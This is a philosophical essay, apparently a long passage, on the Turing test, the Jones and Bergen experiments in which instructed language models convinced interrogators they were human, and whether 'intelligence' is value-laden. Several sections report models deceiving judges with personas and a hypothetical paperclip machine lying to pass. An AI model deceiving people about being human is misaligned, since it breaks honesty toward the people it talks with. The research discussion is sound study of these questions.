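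The reference-fixing model is closer to Pettit's view of "red". People's responses pick out a kind of thing, but its underlying nature determines what belongs to that kind. People first identified water by how it looked, felt and tasted. It turned out to be H2O, and a colourless, tasteless liquid with some other composition would not be water. Wheeler suggests that the underlying nature of intelligence is a computational profile, meaning a way of processing information. Martians made of different stuff could share it with us.

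Proudfoot doesn't choose between the models, and says it would be anachronistic to ask which one Turing had in mind. Wheeler argues that she is committed to transparency anyway, because she holds that facts about a machine's inner computation are no evidence that it is intelligent. He thinks the reference-fixing model fits Turing better, since Turing gave the object's properties as much weight as the judge's state of mind.

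Wheeler considers an expert who refuses to call a machine intelligent because she understands it. He assumes that Turing would have considered her mistaken. On the transparency model, she can be mistaken only because she is the wrong sort of judge, so she is wrong because she disagrees with people who know less than she does. On the reference-fixing model, she is wrong if the machine has the computational profile of intelligence and she has failed to recognise that profile's significance.

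It can be reasonable to disqualify people as judges because they know too much. Someone who has heard a joke fifty times, for example, is a poor judge of whether it is funny. But few people think a joke has a hidden nature that could show everyone was wrong to laugh, so a defender of transparency who relies on this comparison makes intelligence look very dependent on its audience. It is also unclear whether Turing thought the expert was mistaken. In 1952 he said that one might be tempted to define thinking as the mental processes "that we don't understand". On that definition, once the expert understood the machine, it would no longer count as thinking for her.

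Wheeler also argues that the transparency model may be circular. We can explain what it is to be red in terms of visual sensations, without assuming that anything is red. But judging that something is intelligent takes intelligence, so an account of intelligence in terms of such judgements seems to presuppose what it is meant to explain. Wheeler presents this as a threat to the model, not a refutation. The problem is less serious for Proudfoot's criterion, which applies only to computers and can take the human judges' intelligence for granted, than for anyone using the transparency model to explain intelligence in general.

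Wheeler thinks that a machine might pass the test without being intelligent, just as fool's gold looks like gold but is a different mineral. If a machine fools the judges, we provisionally count it as intelligent, on the assumption that it has the right computational profile, and we can withdraw the verdict if we later find that it doesn't. An intelligent machine might also never impress anybody, just as a tiny sample of H2O in Siberia would be water even if it never looked or felt like water to anyone.

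This makes the test less vulnerable to counterexamples, but it gives up the guarantee in Proudfoot's criterion that a machine which passes is intelligent. The model also requires a single underlying nature to discover. Jade turned out to be two minerals, and people kept calling both jade. If a machine passed the test but processed information quite differently from a human, we might deny that it was intelligent, as we deny that fool's gold is gold, or we might call it intelligent anyway, as we call both minerals jade. We could not decide which to do just from knowing how it worked.

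### Subjectivity and social consensus

Proudfoot defends her reading against Bernardo Gonçalves's charge that it makes intelligence subjective. Gonçalves counts a decision as objective only if it depends solely on properties of the object that a scientific instrument could measure. He also objects that an emotional concept would not help anyone build an intelligent machine, and that Turing would have done better to build a machine simply to deceive.

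Proudfoot accepts that her criterion is subjective if "objective" means independent of minds. But judgements can also be objective in the sense of free from personal bias, and the game excludes much of that bias by hiding the machine and including a human competitor. She also points out that engineers can use a test to check whether they have succeeded, even if it doesn't show them how to succeed. They could set a series of increasingly hard tests, starting with a child as the human player and ending with an adult. She sees no reason to think that a machine built only to deceive, for example by producing canned remarks, would do better than other machines.

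These are good replies to the complaint that the test is arbitrary, but they are less relevant to whether intelligence depends on a judge. Similarly, a well-run wine tasting can eliminate favouritism, but the wine's quality may still depend on human palates.

Shlomo Danziger goes further than Proudfoot. He thinks that for Turing a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it as intelligent, and that success in the game only helps to bring this about. Proudfoot replies that Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, and often mocked public opinion about machines. Turing also expected people to watch a machine do something impressive and then say "I wouldn't call it thinking", so he could hardly have relied on the game to change their minds.

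A jury is a kind of poll, but each of Turing's jurors has questioned a particular machine without knowing what it was, whereas people answering a Gallup poll may never have talked to one. Proudfoot's criterion therefore doesn't make a machine intelligent whenever most people say it is. Social change may still affect which machines meet the criterion, because average interrogators come from the public, and the public can learn. A program that fools people who have never talked to a computer may not fool their grandchildren. Fooling the first group would be enough to satisfy the criterion, unless Proudfoot specified which generation's average she meant.

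### The giant look-up table

Block argued in 1981 that a machine could pass the test without any intelligence. He imagined programmers who work out in advance a sensible reply to everything a judge could type, at every point in every conversation of a certain length. The machine finds the conversation so far in an enormous table and prints the reply stored there. It would talk as well as a person, but Block thought all the intelligence it displayed would be its programmers'. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, philosophers often describe this case, known as "Blockhead", as a knockdown objection to the test.

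Nobody could build such a table. Suppose the judge makes only ten remarks and chooses each from a list of 1,000. The number of possible sequences is

1,000¹⁰ = 10³⁰

Programmers filling in a trillion replies a second would need more than thirty billion years to complete the table, and a real conversation would require a far larger one. Block later accepted that such a machine is logically but not physically possible.

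Newman had made a similar point in the 1952 discussion. He said it would take only an hour or so to write a routine that made the Manchester computer find the best chess move by analysing every possible variation, if nobody minded its taking "thousands of millions of years" to run. Newman's routine would calculate its moves, whereas Block's machine would look up its replies, but both rely on going through every possibility. Turing agreed that time was the real technical difficulty, but he was encouraged that brains can do these things reasonably quickly.

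Even though the table is impossible to build, a behaviourist must either accept that it would be intelligent or add something to the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is only a disposition to converse sensibly, then anything with that disposition would be intelligent, even a machine that could exist only in theory. Drew McDermott offers some support for the first option. Proudfoot reports his argument that a giant look-up table could be computationally equivalent to a very clever program.

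Moor has an easier answer, which is that the machine's conversation would be good evidence of thinking until somebody looked inside and found the table. Proudfoot replies that any reading of the test on which passing doesn't logically guarantee intelligence has the same advantage, and that Turing himself answered that such a machine would be impractical.

Her criterion uses that answer by including the words "in the actual world", which exclude the table. Philosophers who think colours are response-dependent often add a similar restriction. But the restriction doesn't explain what is wrong with the table. An average interrogator would find it just as intelligent as a machine that worked out the same replies for itself. If the calculations were wrong and somebody built the table, it would meet the criterion.

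On Wheeler's model, the table could be fool's gold. The judges would be right to call it intelligent provisionally and to change their minds when they found out how it worked. But to justify changing their minds, they would have to know which computational profile the table lacked, and Wheeler leaves that open.

### A machine that nobody tests

Suppose somebody builds a machine that could pass Turing's test, but nobody ever tests it. A behaviourist would say it is intelligent anyway, because it would converse sensibly if anyone talked to it. People may have to decide what counts as a sensible reply, but whether the machine would give one doesn't depend on their opinion. For Moor, the machine is intelligent if the right processes are going on inside it, and a judge's verdict would only be evidence of them. Somebody who thinks intelligence is independent of human judgement can therefore accept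 Turing's test on either reading.

Proudfoot can also call the untested machine intelligent, because what matters is its capacity to appear intelligent, just as a tomato in a dark cupboard can still be red. But this is a capacity to affect a certain kind of judge. Her criterion allows for other ways of being intelligent, so it doesn't by itself show that all intelligence depends on judges. To show that, she needs the stronger claim that no property of a machine could be enough for intelligence apart from people's responses to it. She bases this claim on Turing's remark about emotional concepts. On Wheeler's model, people's responses determine what the word "intelligence" refers to, but after that every judge could be wrong about a particular machine.

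The paperclip machine understands people and would lie to them, so it could probably pass the test if passing led to more paperclips. By Proudfoot's criterion it would then be intelligent, whatever its goal. Someone who disagreed might adopt Wheeler's model and argue that the underlying nature of intelligence includes the ability to question one's own goals. Further conversation wouldn't settle the matter, because the machine could convincingly claim to doubt its goal whether or not it did.

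## What judges in Turing tests detect

A judge in Turing's test only has to decide whether the paperclip machine is human, though she may never find out whether it really doubts its goal. Researchers have run versions of the test since the 1970s, and some have recorded what the judges asked and why they decided as they did. We can therefore study what changes judges' decisions and when those decisions are wrong.

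### Jones and Bergen's experiments

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), people played the three-player game against large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of human writing. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a longer version of the game.

The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human contestant. The interrogator exchanged text messages with the human contestant and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was human. A typical round had eight messages.

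Jones and Bergen gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B one of two instructions. The shorter one told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and added some information about the game and recent news. The longer one also gave it the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. An older model, GPT-4o, received only the shorter instruction. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If interrogators couldn't tell even ELIZA from a person, a score of 50 per cent for the other machines might only mean that the interrogators were guessing.

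This is how often interrogators picked each machine as the human:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 185 of 254 |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% | 65% | 139 of 247 |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% | 47% | 47 of 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 50 of 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 31 of 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 27 of 125 |

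Judges took GPT-4.5 for human in 73 per cent of games with the persona and 36 per cent without it. For LLaMa, the figures were 56 and 38 per cent. Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if judges take it for human at a rate not significantly below 50 per cent, so both models passed with the persona. Without it, both failed among the undergraduates, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group.

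Turing's pass mark depends on how well a man imitates a woman, so it is not exactly 50 per cent. *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025) reports 37 rounds of that game, played at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, in which the men fooled the interrogator 21 times. With so few games, this result is not significantly different from chance, so 50 per cent looks like a fair substitute.

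But when Temtsin and colleagues put the model GPT-4-Turbo in the man's place, interrogators identified it in 36 games out of 37. The games had no time limit and lasted about 14 minutes on average. Temtsin and colleagues suspect that five minutes is too short for interrogators to examine the contestants properly. They think researchers have mistaken the five-minute limit for a rule of the test, when it comes from Turing's prediction that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes.

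Time probably doesn't explain the difference. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with 205 Prolific workers and 15-minute games. GPT-4.5 was no longer available, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 89 of 150 games, LLaMa in 84 of 151 and ELIZA in 16 of 95. The instructions may matter more. Temtsin and colleagues told their model to answer in formal language, which is nearly the opposite of telling it to use slang. Their model was also older, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the instructions.

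Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) used still longer games, of 30 to 100 minutes, in Finnish. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it would have seen much less Finnish than English and because everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and three were undecided. The model passed by the standard the researchers had set in advance, but 36 games are too few to rule out that the judges were somewhat better than chance. Segersven and Henttonen also gave the model the length of each human answer to match, which may have helped it.

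### What the judges asked about

Turing imagined an interrogator asking for sonnets, sums and chess moves. Jones and Bergen sorted the questions from 1,023 five-minute games and found that interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of the games. Interrogators made small talk about things like the other player's job or day in 61 per cent of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. A game could fall into several categories.

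The reasons they gave for their verdicts were similar. Twenty-seven per cent concerned style, such as a typo or "humanly" language, and 23 per cent concerned how the conversation flowed, such as whether the player kept avoiding questions. Many people said that one of the players felt right. They cited knowledge and reasoning much less often. In Finland, Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 judgements into five types. The two largest were based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes (73 judgements), and on language (58). None of the five types was about how well a player reasoned.

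Judges had good reason to ignore how well a player reasoned, because their job was to find the human, not the cleverer player. When machines could barely hold a conversation, a sensible answer to a hard question was a fair sign of a person. A judge who knows the machine can also answer it learns little by asking. According to Jones and Bergen, not knowing something was one of the most reliable reasons for judging a player human.

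So the same model can pass or fail with the same abilities. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its score but didn't change how much mathematics it knew.

Knowing how to seem human is arguably an ability in itself, and one that GPT-4.5 lacked until it was told what to do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models could behave in a human way but were not as good at working out what that would take. This could be a real weakness, since predicting what a stranger expects of a human being requires theory of mind. But GPT-4.5 passed despite this weakness, because Jones and Bergen had already worked out how it should behave. ChatGPT 5.2 worked this out for itself when Segersven and Henttonen asked it to suggest an instruction for the game. It wrote that the aim was to be credible as an ordinary person, not to appear intelligent or helpful, and advised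 against lists, balanced arguments and understanding everything too quickly.

Jones and Bergen argue that a machine could not pass by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than about half of the real people it meets. This is partly right, since slang would not have made up for ELIZA's inability to follow a conversation. But when both players could follow the conversation, judges in these games often decided between them by manner. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether the human contestants would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

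GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is also odd because interrogators would have picked it only about half the time if they had found it indistinguishable from a person. They evidently noticed some difference between the two players and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Jones and Bergen's explanation is that interrogators compare each player with their own idea of what humans and machines are like, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a human does. In the Finnish games, for example, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human 23 times, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. They had usually noticed a real difference, but the machine wrote more colloquially than the human.

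### People taken for machines, and machines for people

In the three-player game, an interrogator who mistakes the machine for the person must also mistake the person for the machine, so nobody can tell from her verdict which of them misled her. In the two-player version she judges only one witness, so errors about machines and errors about people can be counted separately. In an earlier two-player study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, judges thought the best model was human 77 per cent of the time and real people only 71 per cent of the time, which means they were wrong about people in more than a quarter of cases.

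Judges can mistake a person for a machine because the person knows too much. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first Loebner Prize contest, held in Boston in 1991, in which ten judges talked to six programs and two people, each on one chosen topic. Cynthia Clay, one of the two people, discussed Shakespeare, and three judges took her for a computer. At least one of them thought no human would know so much about the subject.

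Five judges in the same contest took a program by Joseph Weintraub for a person. It worked much as ELIZA did, by picking out key words and turning the judge's sentences into questions, often with garbled grammar. But Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so its nonsense seemed to suit the topic. The rules also forbade judges to use "trickery or guile", which ruled out typing gibberish to see whether the program would repeat it. Shieber adds that the judges knew at least two of the players were human, so anyone who took Clay for a computer had to count some computer as a person. The organiser replied that this could have forced the mistake in only two cases.

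Other weak programs have succeeded by having an excuse for poor replies. In 1972, psychiatrists read interviews with paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that imitated one, and could tell them apart no better than chance. PARRY often failed to respond to what somebody had said, but so do paranoid people. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, joked that an ordinary typewriter could imitate a patient who never responds at all. The psychiatrists were also at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask their own questions. Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found that people who only read the transcript of a Turing test judge less accurately than interrogators.

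In 2014 the University of Reading announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. It played a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation. Temtsin and colleagues see a strong resemblance between Goostman and the slangy young persona that Jones and Bergen used in their two-player study. The resemblance suggests that a well-chosen character can lower a judge's standards, though it doesn't mean that GPT-4.5 is as weak a program as Goostman.

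Some of ELIZA's 31 successes came from judges' expectations of AI rather than their gullibility. These judges picked it because it was sarcastic, or because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. They had come to expect machines to be fluent and polite, so the clumsy, rude replies of a 1960s program could seem human.

*Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of how far artificial networks resemble the brain, suggests that ChatGPT may not appear human because it replies too quickly and makes too few mistakes. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, since experimenters usually handicap the machine before the test. Jones and Bergen delayed each message according to its length, and Temtsin and colleagues told their model to make grammatical errors. Such handicaps would be strange in a test meant to measure only ability.

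### French's seagulls

Long before these experiments, Robert French argued in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990) that the test is too closely tied to human beings. He imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they can never tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jet aircraft and bats all fail, because their test detects only flight like a seagull's. French thought that Turing's test similarly detects only intelligence like a human's, and that only something that had experienced the world as we have could pass.

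French's argument relies on what he calls subcognitive questions, which reveal associations people have formed without noticing. An interrogator might ask how good "Flugly" would be as a name for a teddy bear or for a glamorous film star. The word faintly suggests "ugly" but also "snugly" and "cuddly", so most people would accept it for the bear. The interrogator could put many such questions to a sample of people the day before the test, then identify as human the player whose answers came closer to theirs. French argued that nobody could program all the associations into a machine, because there are too many and they come from a lifetime of experiences such as baking cakes and falling off bicycles. He also thought that no rule could keep such questions out, since even a question about an analogy or a joke draws on the same associations. Someone with eyes on her knees might be as intelligent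 as anyone else, but she would experience crawling and long trousers differently, and enough questions would reveal that difference.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a machine could find the associations in text. He used a search engine to count how often words beginning with "Flu" appeared near a word such as "bear", and divided by how often that word appeared at all:

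score = pages with both words close together ÷ pages with "bear"

Turney limited the count to pages that also contained "teddy", and chose similar context words for the other questions. The scores were 421 ÷ 508,833 for the bear, 4 ÷ 21,682 for an accountant in a comic film and 1 ÷ 12,216 for a glamorous actress. On a scale from 1 to 10 these became 10, 2 and 1, which matched the order French expected. Two of the scores rest on very few pages, and Turney had to turn each question into a search himself, but a program without a body had produced the kind of answer that French thought would require having lived a human life.

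Large language models are much stronger evidence for Turney's point. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective at exposing machines, perhaps because people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Their interrogators didn't use French's method of polling people in advance, so a machine might pass their test and fail his. Segersven and Henttonen also mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear. But French's claim that only something with human experience could pass is false of the tests people have run.

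French's claim that the test favours human intelligence still holds, and Turney agrees with it. Defenders of Turing reply that he offered only a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. French accepts this, and agrees that anything that passed Turing's test would be intelligent. The islanders in his parable likewise say that failing their test proves nothing. He objects that a test only a seagull can pass is not much use for understanding flight.

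### What a pass or a failure is evidence of

French could accept passing as sufficient for intelligence because he expected it to be nearly impossible. Judges make mistakes easily, which makes that claim harder to defend. ELIZA fooled some interrogators but failed overall, and PARRY and Weintraub's program succeeded only where judges' questions were restricted, so none of them is a counterexample. GPT-4.5's interrogators could ask what they liked, so it had to follow whatever they said and reply in character, which takes a considerable command of language.

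We can measure how much one verdict tells us by dividing the rate at which interrogators picked one machine by the rate at which they picked another:

GPT-4.5 with persona compared with ELIZA: 0.73 ÷ 0.23 ≈ 3.2

GPT-4o compared with ELIZA: 0.216 ÷ 0.233 ≈ 0.93

Suppose we know only that an interrogator took a machine for the human, and that the machine was equally likely beforehand to be ELIZA or GPT-4.5 with its persona. The odds are then about three to one that it was GPT-4.5. If the two candidates were instead ELIZA and GPT-4o, the odds would stay close to even, although GPT-4o can do many things that ELIZA can't.

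A pass is therefore good evidence that a machine, given a particular instruction, can meet a particular group of judges' expectations of a human during a conversation. It is weaker evidence of general intelligence, and how much weaker depends on what the judges asked. A pass in text may not carry over to speech, since human judges in *Human or Machine?* (2026) correctly classified 73 per cent of spoken dialogues. Judges also learn, and a Finn who had read Segersven and Henttonen's results should no longer treat colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author.

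A machine may fail a Turing test because it misunderstood a question or because it answered one too well, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

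## Whether the word "intelligent" describes or praises

An interrogator in Turing's test can ask whatever she likes, but the people who write an intelligence test have to choose the questions beforehand. They might include vocabulary and shape puzzles but leave out consoling a friend or haggling over a price. In *Making Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue that nobody can make this choice without relying on values. They apply the same argument to benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems.

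Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li build on the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson. Anderson (2002), in *Situated knowledge and the interplay of value judgments and evidence*, set out the feminist view that science takes sides on social and political questions, and that it should. The argument concerns intelligence as something people have more or less of, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is a thick concept, so to call something intelligent is both to describe what it can do and to praise it.
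2. Nobody can measure every ability, so anyone who measures intelligence must select some.
3. Facts about what people or machines can do don't settle the selection. People select the abilities they value.
4. So no boundary between the abilities that count as intelligence and those that don't is free of values.

IQ tests show how purposes guide the selection. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon devised the first one in 1905 to find schoolchildren who had difficulty learning, so they needed tasks relevant to schoolwork. British schools later used intelligence tests to decide which children took longer, more academic courses. One modern test has up to 15 tasks, such as explaining how two words are alike and repeating a list of digits.

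Benchmarks differ in the same way. SuperGLUE, whose makers wanted to measure progress towards general-purpose language understanding, averages a program's scores on eight language tasks. HELM, a later benchmark, also tests whether a program can recognise abusive comments, and its makers say openly that they chose tasks for their importance to society. A made-up example shows how much such choices can matter:

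| Program | Translation | Recognising abuse | Average, equal weights | Average, translation counting three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 75 | 82.5 |
| B | 75 | 80 | 77.5 | 76.25 |

B wins if the two tasks count equally, and A wins if translation counts for more, although neither program has changed.

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, find similar choices in definitions of artificial general intelligence, roughly machine intelligence that rivals human intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which excludes abilities that nobody pays for. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed testing whether a machine could walk into an average American home and make coffee. A program could do the accounts of every firm in the country and still fail Wozniak's test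 because it can't physically handle objects.

The weak point is the claim that people select the abilities they value. Geologists also have to choose what to study, and they pay more attention to earthquakes that kill people than to harmless tremors, but nobody concludes that an earthquake's strength is a matter of values. Researchers might also select an ability because it helps explain other things. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li call such considerations epistemic values, meaning values that concern getting at the truth, and they accept that science needs them. To reach their conclusion, they have to show that epistemic values aren't enough to decide which abilities to select.

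The psychologists Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham propose studying whatever is common to people's scores on many different mental tasks, instead of trying to define "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that this would identify only the most general ability, not narrower ones such as working memory, and that researchers would still have to judge whether it was worth measuring. Researchers must also decide which tasks count as "mental" before they can run the statistics. This shows that choosing what to measure involves purposes, but not that those purposes are always ethical or political.

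### Intelligence and the right to rule

People have used the word to honour some groups and degrade others. In *The Problem with Intelligence*, Cave (2020) traces how people have used mental ability to justify who rules whom. Aristotle held that a person without reason was "a slave by nature", and that men had more reason than women. European colonisers used similar claims to justify taking other people's land. Francis Galton, who invented the word "eugenics", thought that the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and that they should have fewer children.

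During the First World War, American psychologists tested 1.75 million people for the army. One of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results in 1923 to rank "Nordic" people above southern Europeans and Black Americans. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

Cave accepts that this history doesn't discredit the whole science of mental testing. Brigham's values probably made his conclusion attractive to him, but its flaw was that the evidence didn't support it. Nineteenth-century scientists who measured skulls to prove similar rankings had the same problem, and by the middle of the century they had failed because the facts didn't support them. These examples fit poorly with the view that such claims could never be right or wrong.

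Cave also points out that people haven't always admired intelligence so much. In the eighteenth century, they thought hard work and frugality mattered most. They could presumably still tell a clever neighbour from a dull one, which suggests that how much people admire intelligence can change while what the word describes stays much the same.

### What the tests test

The journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that intelligence testers had found anything to measure. In *The Mystery of the "A" Men* (1922), he wrote that people have learned to isolate length and weight, whether in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules, but that an intelligence test is a quite different sort of measure. In *The Reliability of Intelligence Tests* (1922), he imagined asking four sports experts for a test of no more than an hour that would measure every man's athletic capacity throughout his career. The experts would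 have to agree on how much sprinting matters compared with golf.

The psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923) that "intelligence is what the tests test". He called this a narrow definition, to be used only until observation allowed psychologists to extend it, though people often quote it as if it were his whole view. He wished psychologists had picked a more technical term, because the ordinary meaning of "intelligence" is much broader.

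Critics can call Boring's definition circular, because if intelligence is whatever the tests test, nobody can discover that the tests measure something else. Boring mentioned competent army surgeons who scored badly, and someone using "intelligence" in its ordinary sense might take them as evidence against the tests. He compared intelligence to power in physics, the amount of work done in a given time, and concluded that the surgeons had simply taken longer to become good at their jobs. He may have been right, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the definition alone.

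Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think the deeper problem is that psychologists set aside most of what people mean by intelligence and kept the part they could test. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, describes a circular process in which researchers used their definitions, measurements and explanations of intelligence to refine one another without making real progress. Akbay calls this "degenerate bootstrapping", but accepts that a young science can't avoid some bootstrapping. The first people to make thermometers had to rely on their own sense of hot and cold until they had instruments good enough to correct it.

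Boring's solution to the circularity was to compare test scores with other measurements. Psychologists now check whether IQ scores predict school results, health and success at work. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li point out that psychologists choose these outcomes because people care about them, so the choice again depends on values. But the scores could have failed to predict any of these outcomes, so the claim that they do predict them isn't circular.

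### Whether the praise can be separated from the description

If "intelligent" combines a description with praise, we might hope to remove the praise and measure what is left. Philosophers disagree about whether this can be done with thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Vayrynen sets out an argument by John McDowell about an outsider who tries to learn a community's word for some virtue but can't enter into the community's values even in imagination. McDowell thinks this outsider couldn't learn to apply the word to new cases as the insiders do. But he could if the word's meaning were a neutral description with approval added, because he would only need to learn the description.

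The Chewa word *nzelu*, which includes responsibility as well as cleverness, makes this plausible. A visitor who had no idea why anyone would value responsibility in a child might often misjudge which quick-witted children have *nzelu*.

Simon Blackburn thinks that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a word's meaning can be separated, and that we must separate them to criticise people's values. His example is men who call adult women "cute". To object to this, he argues, we have to distinguish the childlike, unthreatening appearance that the men notice from their admiration for it. Cave seems to agree, since he describes his paper as an attempt to disentangle the evaluative aspect of "intelligence". Anyone who complains that the technology industry worships intelligence must be able to recognise it without worshipping it. Vayrynen notes that someone who thinks the parts are inseparable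 could reply that they too can accept that "cute" implies something general about appearance, and deny that such an appearance deserves admiration.

Even if Blackburn is right, the boundary of intelligence may still depend on values. The philosophers Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka suggest that some thick words leave part of their description blank. If we extend their idea to intelligence, the word might mean something like this:

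x is intelligent ↔ x is good, and x has certain mental abilities (the meaning doesn't specify which) that make anything that has them good.

The definition now has separate parts for the description and the praise, but nobody could use it to identify intelligent things without knowing which abilities are good to have. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li could therefore accept Blackburn's view and keep their conclusion.

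On the other hand, the lack of a neutral description doesn't prove that a word is evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* gives the example of pain. We may be unable to say what all pains have in common without using the concept of pain, but "painful" can still be a purely descriptive word. Perhaps we also can't say what a spider's planning and a barrister's cross-examination have in common without using the concept of intelligence, but "intelligent" could still be purely descriptive.

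Vayrynen thinks that thick words convey praise or blame through the way people use them rather than through their meaning. Part of his evidence is that people who reject the ideal of chastity are reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", to say "Isolde isn't chaste", or to ask whether she is. If the praise were part of what "chaste" asserts, it should disappear from the denial and the question, since neither asserts that Isolde is chaste. Many speakers also accept that Isolde can be truthfully and neutrally described as chaste, whether or not chastity is a good thing. Vayrynen thinks the praise stays in the background of the conversation, because everyone knows that most people who use the word share the values that go with it.

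Vayrynen's opponents also have evidence, since "Isolde is chaste, but I'm not saying that's good in any way" sounds wrong to most people. Vayrynen thinks his view can explain this, and his opponents have their own explanations of the reluctance to ask about chastity.

"Intelligent" seems less closely tied to praise than "chaste". An engineer worried about a machine could easily say, "It's intelligent, but I'm not saying that's good in any way." The word resembles "athletic" in this respect, which Vayrynen lists among descriptive words that people often use to praise. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li might answer that the engineer is still praising the machine's skill and only denying that she is glad about it.

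### A brilliant fraudster and a worthless machine

The phrase "brilliant fraudster" doesn't show whether "brilliant" is praise or only description, because both accounts explain it. If praise is part of the word's meaning, a newspaper that calls someone a brilliant fraudster is praising his planning and condemning what he planned, which isn't contradictory. If the word only describes how ingenious his schemes were, readers don't take it as a compliment because he is also called a fraudster.

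Suppose someone won't call the paperclip machine intelligent but will call it cunning and worthless. "Cunning" describes much the same skill as "clever", usually with more suspicion than admiration. On Vayrynen's view, she may already have accepted everything that "intelligent" describes and be refusing only to praise the machine. He mentions Philippa Foot's comparison with someone who accepts that a thing is a dried plum but won't call it a prune, even though it is one.

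If praise is part of the meaning, she has a better case, because a machine with nothing good about it could be cunning without being intelligent. But then she has to explain why the fraudster's skill deserves praise and the machine's doesn't, when both serve worthless ends. She could say that the fraudster is able to ask himself whether fraud is worth the trouble, while the machine never seriously asks this about paperclips. That would be a real difference, but it is a difference in what they can do, so she would no longer be relying on praise alone.

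### What follows if intelligence is value-laden

People who say that intelligence is value-laden may mean that we use values to choose which abilities to measure, that the measurement itself involves value judgements, or that there is no fact to measure. These claims require different premises, and comparing "intelligent" with words like "toxic" and "healthy" helps to distinguish them.

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li need only the steps about selection (2 and 3) to show that values determine which abilities people measure, if "value" includes practical purposes. They don't need to show that the word "intelligent" praises anything. Toxicologists similarly test pesticides on honeybees because people want honey and pollinated crops, but those wants don't affect whether a given dose kills half the bees.

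Values could influence the choice of test without affecting its results, so the claim that they enter the measurement itself needs further support. Sometimes values do affect the results. To score a program on recognising abusive comments, researchers first need people to label the comments, and those people disagree. If three out of five call a comment abusive, a program that flags it is right under majority rule and wrong under a rule that requires all five to agree. Whether someone counts as "healthy" can also depend on values. The World Health Organization defines health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and measuring that, unlike measuring blood pressure, requires some view about what it is to live well.

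Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also argue that scientists should demand different amounts of evidence depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a doctor uses a memory test to look for early dementia, and a patient recalls four words out of ten. Whether four is low enough to send her to a specialist depends partly on how bad it is to miss a case and how bad it is to frighten a healthy person. These value judgments affect what the doctor should conclude from the score, but they don't change the score itself.

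Tests can also change the people who take them. If a school gives its best teachers to the pupils with the highest scores, those pupils may do better in later tests, which would make the original scores look more important than they were. The later gap would be real, but the teaching, rather than the pupils' intelligence, may explain some of it.

Anderson has complained that philosophers lack criteria for telling legitimate uses of values in science from illegitimate ones. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li offer a fairly strict criterion. Ethical values may help decide which tasks to use and what kinds of evidence to require, but after that only epistemic values should count in evaluating the research. By this standard, Brigham should not have let his views about race influence what he concluded from the army's data.

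None of this shows that there is no fact to measure. That conclusion needs the extra premise that a property isn't real if people's interests explain why they have a word for it, and "toxic" is a counterexample. McDowell's argument doesn't supply this premise. He was arguing against philosophers who think value judgements express attitudes and can't be true or false in the ordinary way, so someone who accepted his argument could still think it true that a person is intelligent.

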